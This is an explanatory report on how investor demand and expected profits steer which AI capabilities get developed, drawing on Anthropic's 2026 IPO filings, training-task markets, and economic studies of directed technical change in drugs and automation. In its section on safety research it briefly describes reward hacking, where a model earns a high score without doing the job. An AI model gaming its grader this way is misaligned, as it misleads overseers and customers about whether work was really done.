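# How investor demand shapes which AI capabilities get developed, and whether safety research can redirect it

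## What does it mean for investment to set the direction of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that can write text, produce software and answer questions. The most capable ones are large language models, which learn first from an enormous amount of text and then by practicing scored tasks. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies must spend a great deal to build a model before any customer pays for it. Investors provide this money because they expect a return, so their expectations can influence which abilities AI systems acquire. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the general pattern in which research effort moves toward the inventions that firms expect to be most profitable.

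Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By then it had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Whether money on this scale determines what kind of AI people get, or only how soon they get it, depends on how companies allocate it.

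### From expected revenue to capability and back

Investment's influence on AI begins with a guess about future sales. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, Anthropic estimated that the world's knowledge workers did $40 trillion worth of work in 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* treated that figure as the company's implied market, although Anthropic did not call it that.

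Investors fund AI companies based on a guess about what will pay off, rather than on current sales. Mint reported that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. The yearly figures in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* add up to about $21.3 billion in revenue from the start of 2023 to June 2026, so investors had put in more than six times as much as customers. Most of that money was still unspent, as the company held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. A reserve of that size presumably lets a young company sign contracts for computing power that run for up to ten years.

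Some investors also sell AI companies the computing power that their investment helps pay for. According to Daily Sabah, Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Amazon can gain both from a rise in the value of its stake and from selling computing power. Those sales depend on how much computing Anthropic uses, whatever its models are good at, so this part of the incentive favours more AI without favouring any particular capability.

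Companies turn funding into computing power, data and staff. Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents this conversion with a single quantity, effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with improvements in software. More investment yields more effective compute, which yields more capable systems, so in a model of this form investment can change how much capability there is but not which kind.

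A company shapes which capabilities its model develops when it chooses what to train it on. After its first training on text, a model goes through reinforcement learning: it attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. A task might be to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests, or to build a summary table in a copy of Excel. Companies have to decide which tasks are worth the expense. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, questioned 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them these tasks. Most prices fell between $200 and $2,000 per task, and one seller, Mechanize, estimates that a company then spends about $2,400 on computing for each task.

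Mathematics and programming tasks came first. Barber and Denain found demand growing for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, while one person thought that mathematics "might be shrinking". A founder of one of the start-ups, who sells these tasks and so has reason to talk up the market, said that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Investor demand explains only the focus on what is valuable. Mathematics was an early favourite largely because a computer can check the answer, so technical convenience also steers development.

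Training produces a capability, the company builds a product on it, and the product brings in revenue. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic's early focus on programming tasks helped it win business customers. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, describes how revenue then funds the next round of computing power and research. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar concludes that revenue tracks available computing power. But both roughly tripled each year, so the figures cannot show which drove the other, and by her own account each feeds the other. Computing capacity also does not measure what the models learned to do.

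Customers provide AI companies with information as well as money. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists real-world feedback and a clearer view of demand among the gains from wider use, and *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes signals from customers' use as a way to improve the whole system. A use that already sells therefore generates both the funds and the evidence for developing it further, so an early success can partly sustain itself.

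Investors exert this influence mainly by deciding whether to provide funding. At Anthropic, they could hardly exert it by voting. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and the company must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose.

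### Investors and customers, applications and capabilities, speed and direction

*Investor demand* is investors' willingness to pay for work on an AI application because they expect a return. Customer demand is users' willingness to pay for the product. Investors may have to predict sales before anyone has tried the product, while customers only have to decide whether they like it.

Investor demand and customer demand can diverge within days. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that shortly before the share sale, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some financial details. On the first day of trading, its market value returned to about $2 trillion. Meanwhile, customers kept buying, and third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter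 revenue, according to The Tech Portal's figures.

Investors may also finance an ability that no customer has asked for. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core plan as building AI that builds better AI. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic would benefit from such an ability by using it to develop every later product faster.

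An *application* is a use of AI that someone pays for, and a *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone pays for it. Driving, for example, is a capability, with taxi services and parcel delivery among its applications. Investors put a price on applications, but training changes capabilities, and one capability usually serves many applications, including some that nobody had in mind.

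*Direction of development* means which capabilities and designs companies develop relative to others, while speed is how fast all of them advance. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace" the training and release of AI systems for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise concerns speed, because the company could keep it and still deliver the same systems later. He also said that more of the company's talent would have to go into checking those systems, which concerns direction because it would move people from one kind of work to another.

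### Why direction is hard to define for a general-purpose model

The direction of investment is harder to trace in AI than in drugs or cars. When a drug company moves money from heart disease to cancer, it gets more cancer drugs and fewer heart drugs, and an economist can count them. When a car maker moves engineers from petrol engines to batteries, the patents fall into separate classes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) groups AI with the steam engine, electricity and the printing press as a general-purpose technology, one that can enter virtually every sector of the economy. Because a single model serves all those sectors at once, investment in it does not divide neatly by use.

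Investors' power over the direction of AI depends on how far training in one skill improves others. In a hypothetical example, one unit of training on programming raises programming by 4 points, and one unit on mathematics raises mathematics by 4. If neither helps the other, moving a unit from mathematics to programming leaves programming 4 points higher and mathematics 4 points lower than they would have been. If each also raises the other by 2, the same move shifts them by only 2 points each. If each raises the other by the full 4, the move changes nothing, so investors can't influence direction by funding one over the other.

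AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which seems at first to count against the idea that AI development has a direction. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reduced models' scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, to as few underlying dimensions as possible. One dimension, on which every test counted positively, captured about half of all the variation. In a related Epoch AI analysis of 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings on two tests was almost as high when the tests came from different fields (0.68) as when they came from the same field (0.79).

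Epoch AI points out that this pattern has two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. A second, smaller dimension in the data gives Epoch AI slight reason to favor the contingent view. Models scored high on it if they were good at multi-step computer tasks and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's known priorities. This evidence is weak because the second dimension barely stands out from random noise.

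Training experiments are more informative because researchers vary the training data and measure the effect. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of the same open model, each on 3,000 tasks from one of six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training tasks came from another field. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting the behaviour of programs, and questions about tables improved substantially only with training on the same kind of task. The researchers suspect that the model's original training text already contained plenty of mathematics, code and science, so practice in almost any field helped the model use that knowledge. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which data from all four of its fields improved mathematics,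 while logic and puzzles improved mainly with their own data.

Training a model in one field can even make it worse at another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. This seems to conflict with *Breaking Barriers* (2025), which compared the reasoning steps that models take in different fields and found mathematics and programming more similar to each other than either was to knowledge-heavy questions. The difficulty of the tasks may explain part of the conflict. When Cheng and colleagues trained on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a mixed set, the score on a demanding mathematics test rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on an easy programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

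Cheng and colleagues worked with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading commercial systems, where carry-over may well be stronger. Still, the results put real models somewhere between the deep and the contingent world, since spending on one paid use improves others, but unevenly. Companies now buy training tasks for spreadsheet work, among other things, and the weak carry-over to tables suggests that more training on mathematics would probably not have supplied that skill.

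### What would count as a change of direction

In the simplest case, spending moves from one skill to another, and the balance between those skills changes as a result. For example, a company might halve its purchases of mathematics tasks and buy office tasks instead. If its next model gains more on office work than on mathematics, the direction has changed, even though both scores went up.

A change in how an AI system is designed can matter more than a change in how skilled it is. A company can build a tool that drafts an answer and waits, or an agent that acts on its own over hours or days. Friar says OpenAI's next phase is agents that run continuously and take action across other software. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that makes them more productive. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes his proposals for using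 taxes, research subsidies and oversight to steer development toward AI that makes workers more productive. His distinction doesn't match the one between tools and agents, since a simple tool can put a clerk out of a job and an agent can work under a person's supervision. Acemoglu has also argued that externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide) can steer innovation away from what would be best for society, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies this argument to AI.

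The goal of training can change as well. A developer could train the same chatbot to give accurate answers or to keep people talking, and these goals would conflict whenever the accurate answer was short or unwelcome. How the product makes money can affect which goal the developer chooses. Advertising and commerce support OpenAI's free tier, and advertising generally brings in more revenue the more people use a service. That revenue would give OpenAI a motive to train for engagement, though this does not establish that it does.

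### Safety research and three possible answers

*Safety research* here means any work intended to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, as well as tests for dangerous behaviour and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. We define the term by the work's intention because its effect is disputed.

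Safety research also overlaps with ordinary product work. The people Barber and Denain questioned said the quality they most wanted in a training task was resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job. Safety researchers worry about this because a system that cheats its grader may be hard to control, while sales departments worry that the customer's spreadsheet will be wrong. Solving the problem changes what the company can sell, which is how safety research affects investment.

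Safety research may redirect investment toward safer systems by making them cheaper or more useful. A company can then earn more from a safer design, and funders have a reason to back it over a riskier one.

Safety research may instead open markets for riskier systems. Few firms would give an unreliable agent access to their bank accounts. If research made the agent reliable enough to sell, thousands of firms could give it that access, and the total danger could grow even as each agent became less likely to fail.

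Safety research may also have little effect on what investors fund. Companies might have done the same work anyway to satisfy their customers, or the research might matter too little to investors, compared with the price of computing power and the appeal of large markets, to move much money either way. Measuring its effect requires comparing what investors funded after a piece of safety research with what they would have funded without it, and nobody can observe the latter directly.

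## How do expected profits decide what gets invented?

Economists who study older industries also can't observe what investors would otherwise have funded, so they look for events that made one kind of invention more profitable than another for reasons unrelated to the inventors' work. The theory of directed technical change predicts how research responds to such events, and the drug industry has been a good place to test it.

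### From scarce workers to large markets

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) credits the economist John Hicks with the first explicit discussion of the theory that expected profits shape what gets invented. In 1932 Hicks argued that when something needed for production becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If farm wages rise, for example, a machine that does the work of ten people saves a farmer more money, so more inventors try to build one. In 1962 H. J. Habakkuk used similar reasoning to argue that a shortage of skilled workers had shaped American machinery in the nineteenth century.

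In the 1960s economists tried to build this idea into theories of growth. According to Acemoglu, they assumed a rule for how technology would develop, and their results depended heavily on the rule they chose. His own models, which he began publishing in 1998, replace the rule with a choice that researchers make between two technologies. Whoever invents something earns the profit from selling it, so researchers choose the technology in which they expect a new invention to earn more.

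An invention earns more when more people can use it (the market size effect) and when the thing it helps produce is scarce and expensive (the price effect, which is close to what Hicks had in mind). These effects can conflict. If a country gains many more university graduates, for example, tools for graduates have more users, but what graduates produce becomes cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily graduates' work can replace that of other workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the price falls only a little, so the market size effect is stronger and inventors turn toward tools for graduates. When σ is below 1, the price falls so much that the price effect is stronger, and inventors turn toward tools for everyone else.

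The American Civil War provided an early test. A naval blockade cut British mills off from the cotton of the American South, and they turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. Acemoglu reports that the economic historian Walker Hanlon found a burst of new patents for spinning technology, but no burst for weaving and no change in patents outside textiles. Inventors had shifted toward spinning rather than inventing more of everything.

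### A funder with two applications

A small model shows how strongly money should respond to expected profits. A funder divides a budget R between two applications, spending R_A on application A and R_B on application B. The output of each is the money spent on it raised to a power α, which lies between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, as would happen if researchers tried their best ideas first. V_A and V_B are what the funder expects to earn from a unit of output in each application. The funder chooses the split that maximises

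V_A·R_A^α + V_B·R_B^α, where R_A + R_B = R.

At the best split, the last dollar earns the same in both applications, since otherwise the funder would gain by moving it. The last dollar spent on A earns α·V_A·R_A^(α−1), and the last dollar spent on B earns α·V_B·R_B^(α−1). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

R_A/R_B = (V_A/V_B)^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2. If A and B are equally valuable, each gets half the budget. If the value of A then doubles, A gets four times as much money as B, and its share of the budget rises from 50% to 80%. Output changes less than spending because it grows with the square root of spending, so A's output rises by about 26% and B's falls by about 37%.

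The size of the response depends on α. The table shows, for three values of α, what happens when A and B start with equal value and A's value then doubles. The last column gives the elasticity of innovation, here the percentage by which A's output rises relative to B's when A's relative value rises by 1%. In this model it equals α/(1−α).

| α | A's share of the budget | Change in A's output | Change in B's output | Elasticity of innovation |
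|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70% | +7% | −10% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 80% | +26% | −37% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 97% | +70% | −89% | 4 |

B loses funding in every row because the budget is fixed. Suppose instead that the funder can raise new money, at a constant cost, for any profitable project. With α = 0.5, doubling A's value then quadruples spending on A and doubles its output, while spending on B and B's output don't change. A's output ends up twice B's in both cases, but work on B shrinks only when the budget is fixed. AI companies may be closer to the second case, since their spending has grown several-fold in a few years.

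The model also assumes that money spent on A does nothing for B, so it leaves out the carry-over between skills in AI training.

### How strongly drug research follows the market

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2003) uses changes in the age of the American population to test whether profit influences drug research. Comparing drug sales with the number of new drugs would prove little, because good drugs create large markets, and the two would rise together even if profit had no influence. The large generation born after the Second World War increased the number of people in their twenties in the 1970s and the number aged 30 to 50 in the following two decades, which enlarged the market for one kind of drug after another. Drug research could not have caused this growth, because it had no influence on how many children Americans had decades earlier.

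Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into more than 30 categories and worked out how much people of each age spent on each category. To measure how each market's size changed over time, they held these spending habits fixed and let only the number of people in each age group, and their incomes, change. In this measure, the market for contraceptives grows when there are more young adults with money to spend, but not when a better contraceptive comes out. They then compared market growth with the number of new drugs in each category between 1970 and 2000, and found that a 1% larger market was associated with 4 to 6% more new drugs.

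That count included generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired and so involve no new invention. In the 2004 revision of *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn found about 5% more non-generic drugs for each 1% of market growth. The number of these drugs tracked the size that the market would reach five years later, which suggests that companies planned ahead. The estimate is imprecise, though, and by the usual statistical standard the data are compatible with anything from about 0.8% to 9.5%.

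Acemoglu and Linn's comparison with drug development costs suggests that a 5% response is plausible. They estimate that a 2% larger market should bring roughly one more non-generic drug to an average category over five years. That growth would be worth about $1 billion in sales over the life of a typical drug, while developing one cost around $800 million. The calculation is rough, partly because a new drug might win fewer sales than the average one.

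Larger expected profits may shift research between diseases much more than they increase total research. Acemoglu and Linn's main estimate covers only the shift between diseases, because it removes anything that affects all drug categories at once. When they left those common changes in, a 1% larger market went with only 0.4% more non-generic drugs. Part of the drop from the main estimate reflects unrelated swings in how many drugs the US regulator approved, but the lower figure still fits the view that total research responds less.

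In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) found a far weaker response. A 1% larger market led to 0.23% more new drugs, on average across drug types. When they assumed the same response for every type, their preferred estimate was only 0.10%.

The two teams measured different things. Dubois and colleagues used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, whereas Acemoglu and Linn used only the American market in their main estimates. Dubois and colleagues counted only new chemical entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient, and left out new versions of existing drugs. They defined market size as the revenue that newly invented drugs would earn over about 20 years. They had only 11 years of sales data, so they estimated the rest from how sales typically rise and fall in each class of drug. Because this revenue depends partly on how good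 the drugs are, they isolated the part they could predict from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases.

Two of these differences explain less of the gap than one might expect. When Acemoglu and Linn counted only drugs with new molecules, they still found a response of about 4.4%. When they added Western Europe and Japan to the market, the response for non-generic drugs was 3.4%. Both figures are imprecise. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team defined a market and estimated the response, and perhaps from the periods they studied.

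The two studies' results are closer in dollars than in percentages. Acemoglu and Linn calculate that about $1 billion in additional sales leads to one more drug, while Dubois and colleagues estimate about $2.5 billion. The percentages differ more because Acemoglu and Linn based theirs on all spending in a category, including older drugs, while Dubois and colleagues used only revenue from new drugs.

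Dubois and colleagues give several reasons to expect an elasticity below 1. Drugs for the same disease compete and lower one another's prices, so each new drug needs a larger increase in demand than the last. In their simplest model, the number of drugs grows with the square root of the number of potential patients, so four times as many patients support only twice as many drugs. Companies may also duplicate one another's research or use up the easier discoveries. They object that an elasticity of 4, the figure they take from Acemoglu and Linn, would imply that each additional drug costs less to invent than the last.

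In the two-application model, an elasticity near 0.25 corresponds to α = 0.2, and an elasticity of 4 to α = 0.8. Doubling an application's expected value would then raise its output by 7% in the first case and 70% in the second. Most of the evidence is nearer the lower end. Dubois and colleagues report that earlier studies generally found elasticities of around 0.5. Acemoglu later examined 279 diseases in 193 countries and found that a 1% heavier burden of disease was associated with only about 0.11% more medical research on it. But burden is an imperfect measure of market size, because people who are ill can't always pay. These studies give good reason to think that research follows expected profits, but much less reason to think that it follows them closely.

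### When the most profitable direction is not the best one

The two-application model also shows how a profit-seeking funder can misallocate a budget. Suppose A and B earn the same, but A does harm to bystanders worth 20% of its value. The funder ignores the harm and splits the budget evenly. With α = 0.5, a funder who counted the harm would spend 0.8² = 0.64 times as much on A as on B, so A would get 39% of the budget.

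Acemoglu examines two such reasons why the market may lead inventors in the wrong direction. One is an externality like the harm in this example. The other is a difference in markups, or how far prices exceed the cost of production. Inventors profit from the markup, so they prefer a product with a high one even if a cheaper product would help people just as much. For example, the melanoma drug Yervoy cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. Patents add to the problem by favoring treatments for late-stage cancer over prevention. A patent lasts for a fixed time, testing uses up part of that time, and companies can test late-stage treatments quickly.

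His model has two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as a cure and a preventive treatment. Researchers work on whichever pays them more, and he compares the resulting balance with the balance that would be best for society. The best ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, divided by the ratio that the market produces, is

[(μ₁/μ₂) · (1+μ₂)/(1+μ₁) · (1−τ₂)/(1−τ₁)]^(σ/(1−δσ)).

Here μ is a technology's markup, τ is the harm it does to others relative to the value it produces, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. δ measures path dependence, which is how much past progress in a technology makes further progress in it easier. A result of 1 means the actual ratio is the best one, and a result of 0.8 means the best ratio is 20% lower than the actual one.

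The exponent in this formula makes small harms matter more than they seem to. When two technologies are close substitutes, researchers switch readily between them, and path dependence amplifies each switch by making the favoured technology easier to improve. If δ × σ exceeds 1, all research eventually goes to one technology, possibly the worse one. Acemoglu's main estimates of δ × σ for automation, health care and energy are below 1.

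For automation, Acemoglu compares technology that replaces workers with other technology. Studies find that the wages of people who lose their jobs fall by about 15%, and he treats this as a loss that employers ignore when they automate. Combining it with an estimate of how many jobs robots eliminate gives a harm of 7%. With an exponent of about 2.8, the best ratio of automation to other technology is 18% below the actual one. He estimates the resulting loss at about 1% of consumption.

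Health care shows a larger distortion. Acemoglu estimates that prices exceed costs by 46% for preventive technologies and by 170% for curative ones. Based on these markups, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is 57% below the actual one, and the loss is equivalent to about 6% of health care consumption. In a separate calculation, he ignores markups and compares how much health 71 technologies provide per dollar. Preventive technologies provide about 60% more health per dollar, which implies a best ratio 42% below the actual one and a loss of up to 18%.

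For energy, he counts the climate damage from fossil fuels. If he counts only damage within the United States, the best ratio of fossil-fuel to clean technology is 56% below the actual one, and the loss is about 3%. Counting damage worldwide would justify ending nearly all research on fossil-fuel technology.

These figures are only rough estimates of the distortion's size. Different versions of the automation estimate put the best ratio anywhere from 9% to 66% below the actual one. In health care, Acemoglu had no detailed data on preventive versus curative inventions, so he estimated σ and δ from how researchers divide their work among diseases, which is a different choice. In automation and energy, he also assumes equal markups and counts harm from only one of the two technologies. Those assumptions guarantee the result that there is too much of that technology, so the estimates can help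 measure the distortion but can't show whether it exists.

Some people object that governments would choose even worse than markets do. Acemoglu accepts that they might, so he concentrates on markups and externalities, which officials can measure without guessing which invention will succeed. He leaves out influences that are harder to measure, such as fashion among researchers. He suggests that many AI researchers regard matching human ability as the most admired achievement, which draws effort toward automation whether or not it is the most profitable choice.

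### Demand or scientific opportunity?

Profit can't direct research toward something that nobody knows how to invent. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966 that market size governs the amount of invention. Many historical accounts instead emphasise how scientists build on one another's discoveries, so that inventions appear when science makes them possible. Acemoglu and Linn cite Paul Ceruzzi's history of computing, which describes important advances made even though leading figures in the field expected the United States to need only a handful of personal computers. The prospect of a large market can hardly have drawn researchers to that work.

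Chance discoveries also weaken the link between what companies pay for and what they get. Viagra came out of research on high blood pressure and chest pain. Dubois and colleagues quote a newspaper report about Ardea, a company that found by accident that an AIDS drug it was developing might treat gout. Ardea then shifted its focus to gout, partly because it hoped for sales of $1 billion a year.

Spending alone can't show whether funders are responding to demand or to opportunity. In the two-application model with α = 0.5, the funder puts 80% of the budget into A if either A's value or the productivity of research on A doubles while the other stays the same. But A's output rises by about 153% when research productivity doubles, compared with 26% when value doubles.

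Researchers can separate the demand and opportunity explanations by finding cases where only one of the two factors changes. Ageing is useful because it changes demand without making any disease easier to treat. The opportunity explanation could still account for the drug results if science happened to advance fastest in the categories whose markets were growing. Acemoglu and Linn tested this by controlling in turn for government research funding, years of life lost to each disease, and earlier trends in drug approvals. They also allowed separate trends for broad classes of drugs and excluded categories where biotechnology firms had been especially active. The response of non-generic drugs to market size persisted in every test. Government funding also had an effect, so demand was probably not the only influence.

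Demand may matter more late in research than early on. Acemoglu and Linn found no relationship between the size of the American market and patents, which companies typically file five to ten years before they can sell a compound. One of their explanations is that companies respond more to profits in the later stages. If so, science would largely determine which compounds companies find, while expected sales would help determine which ones they develop into drugs. The evidence for this is thin, because Acemoglu and Linn had trouble matching patents to diseases and did find a relationship when they included Europe and Japan.

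Another approach is to compare problems of similar scientific difficulty whose sufferers differ in how much they can pay. Acemoglu describes work by Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry that does this for crops. Plant breeders develop varieties that resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries, but neglect the different, closely related pests that farmers face elsewhere. Because the pests are so similar, a difference in scientific difficulty seems unlikely to explain the neglect. Moscona and Sastry estimate that world farm output could rise by about 58% if innovation better suited conditions in poorer countries. Medical research similarly responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

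The opposite test would start with a scientific advance that made one kind of invention much easier while its market stayed the same. If inventors rushed into that field even though its market was small, scientific opportunity would be a better explanation than demand. Tracking spending and results separately would also help, because a field where spending tripled and few inventions followed would have plenty of demand but too little scientific opportunity.

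An AI company that spends heavily on programming tasks may do so because customers value them or because they are easy to grade automatically, which makes these two causes harder to separate in AI.

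## Have AI capabilities developed where investors expected returns?

Programming fits the theory of directed technical change well. Investors expected it to pay, developers trained models for it, and the models became much better at it. Models improved just as much at mathematics even though it earned little, which the theory doesn't explain well. Investors' role in both patterns depends on how their money influences decisions about training and on who can ignore it.

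### How money reaches decisions about training

Private companies, rather than governments or universities, lead AI development. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) therefore expect commercial incentives to shape AI's capabilities. They distinguish four markets: businesses, consumers, governments, and a developer's own operations, such as targeting advertisements. A developer that expects to earn most from businesses has reason to train its models on office work, while one that depends on consumers may care more about conversation or video. This argument from incentives needs to be checked against what developers did.

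Investors can affect what companies build without giving orders. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs*, an essay from a 2024 training programme for AI safety researchers, describes two ways this can happen. Companies that pursue profit are less likely to go bankrupt, and those that don't may never raise enough money to start. Both effects take years and hold only on average. In the short run, according to the essay, investors often fail to stop a company from ruining itself, as happened with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Funding could therefore determine which developers survive without determining what they train next.

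Contracts for computing power add a more immediate pressure. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, it must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. At its third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than those payments. Daily Sabah reports that many of the agreements require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The company can cover the coming year from its reserves, but even after November's share sales, they equal only about a quarter of the total commitment. Anthropic therefore needs its sales to keep growing, which gives it a strong reason to train models for whatever customers will buy in large amounts.

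Customers now supply much of the money that investors once did. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost 201% of its revenue, so investors had to cover at least half of the bill. A year later, they cost 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

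The way these customers pay affects which capabilities are worth developing. Anthropic charges mainly by use, so it earns more from an agent that works through a long task than from a chatbot that answers one question. Customers want each task to cost less, and Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut their cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous version (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

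Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83, and they opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times. It also raised $26 billion privately from Alphabet, Microsoft and four companies that design or make chips, The Tech Portal reports, so more of the money came from firms that sell to the AI industry.

Once a company is listed, investors can also react by selling their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise more money and reduces the value of employees' shares. But shareholders may object to how much a company spends rather than to what it trains. *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes* (Hof, 2026) describes a week in October 2026 when venture firms kept funding AI companies while worries about data centre spending pushed down the shares of SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave. Such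 worries could slow AI development without changing its direction.

### What investors can't decide

The founders' special share and the trust that elects most of the board leave Anthropic's other investors with little power to vote against its choices. Its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column, concludes that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in running the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

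As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can also put its mission ahead of profit in ways that an ordinary company's directors might have trouble defending. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he would run it badly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. They also decide how to measure the public benefit, which is much harder than measuring profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

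Anthropic has already delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express, in one of the industry's several training pauses of 2026. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times reported. Yet Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its overall pace unless its rivals do the same. If he is right, the founders still face pressure from competitors, even though they have protected themselves from their shareholders' votes.

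A commenter on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* points out that OpenAI once advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Another commenter doubted that such a warning would matter much in court unless the company's legal structure supported it.

Researchers have power of their own because they are scarce and can leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. He returned within days. One comment on the essay argues that Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI but could credibly threaten to hire its staff and rebuild its products. OpenAI also had to consider how future investors would view its treatment of Microsoft. But Microsoft's threat worked only because the employees were willing to go, so the episode is evidence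 of the power of talent at least as much as of capital.

According to the essay, investors' power probably varies by company, type of decision and timescale, and the examples of Anthropic and OpenAI support this. Investors have a large say in how much a developer can grow, but little in what it trains next month unless it is about to raise money from them.

### Programming

Some investors openly hope to profit from AI that replaces labor. In February 2026, while Anthropic was raising money at a $350 billion valuation, Sebastian Duesterhoeft of Lightspeed Venture Partners told the Financial Times that AI "captures labour spend" instead of competing for a company's software budget, according to The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software*. Companies generally pay far more for wages than for software, so a product that takes over a whole job can earn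 more than one that helps a worker do it. Programmers are an obvious target because they earn high wages and most of what they produce is text.

Financial Express reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the growth largely to business demand for Claude's programming skills.

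The broader market shows the same pattern, although the best figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic and profits if Anthropic's market looks large. Its report, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, puts business spending on AI programming tools at $34 billion by September 2026, or 44% of the $77.3 billion that businesses spent on all AI applications. Spending on the AI developers' own programming agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, put annual revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at only $2.5 billion. That figure covers one product at an earlier date, so the two estimates may be compatible.

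Models became much better at programming over the same years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the comparison.

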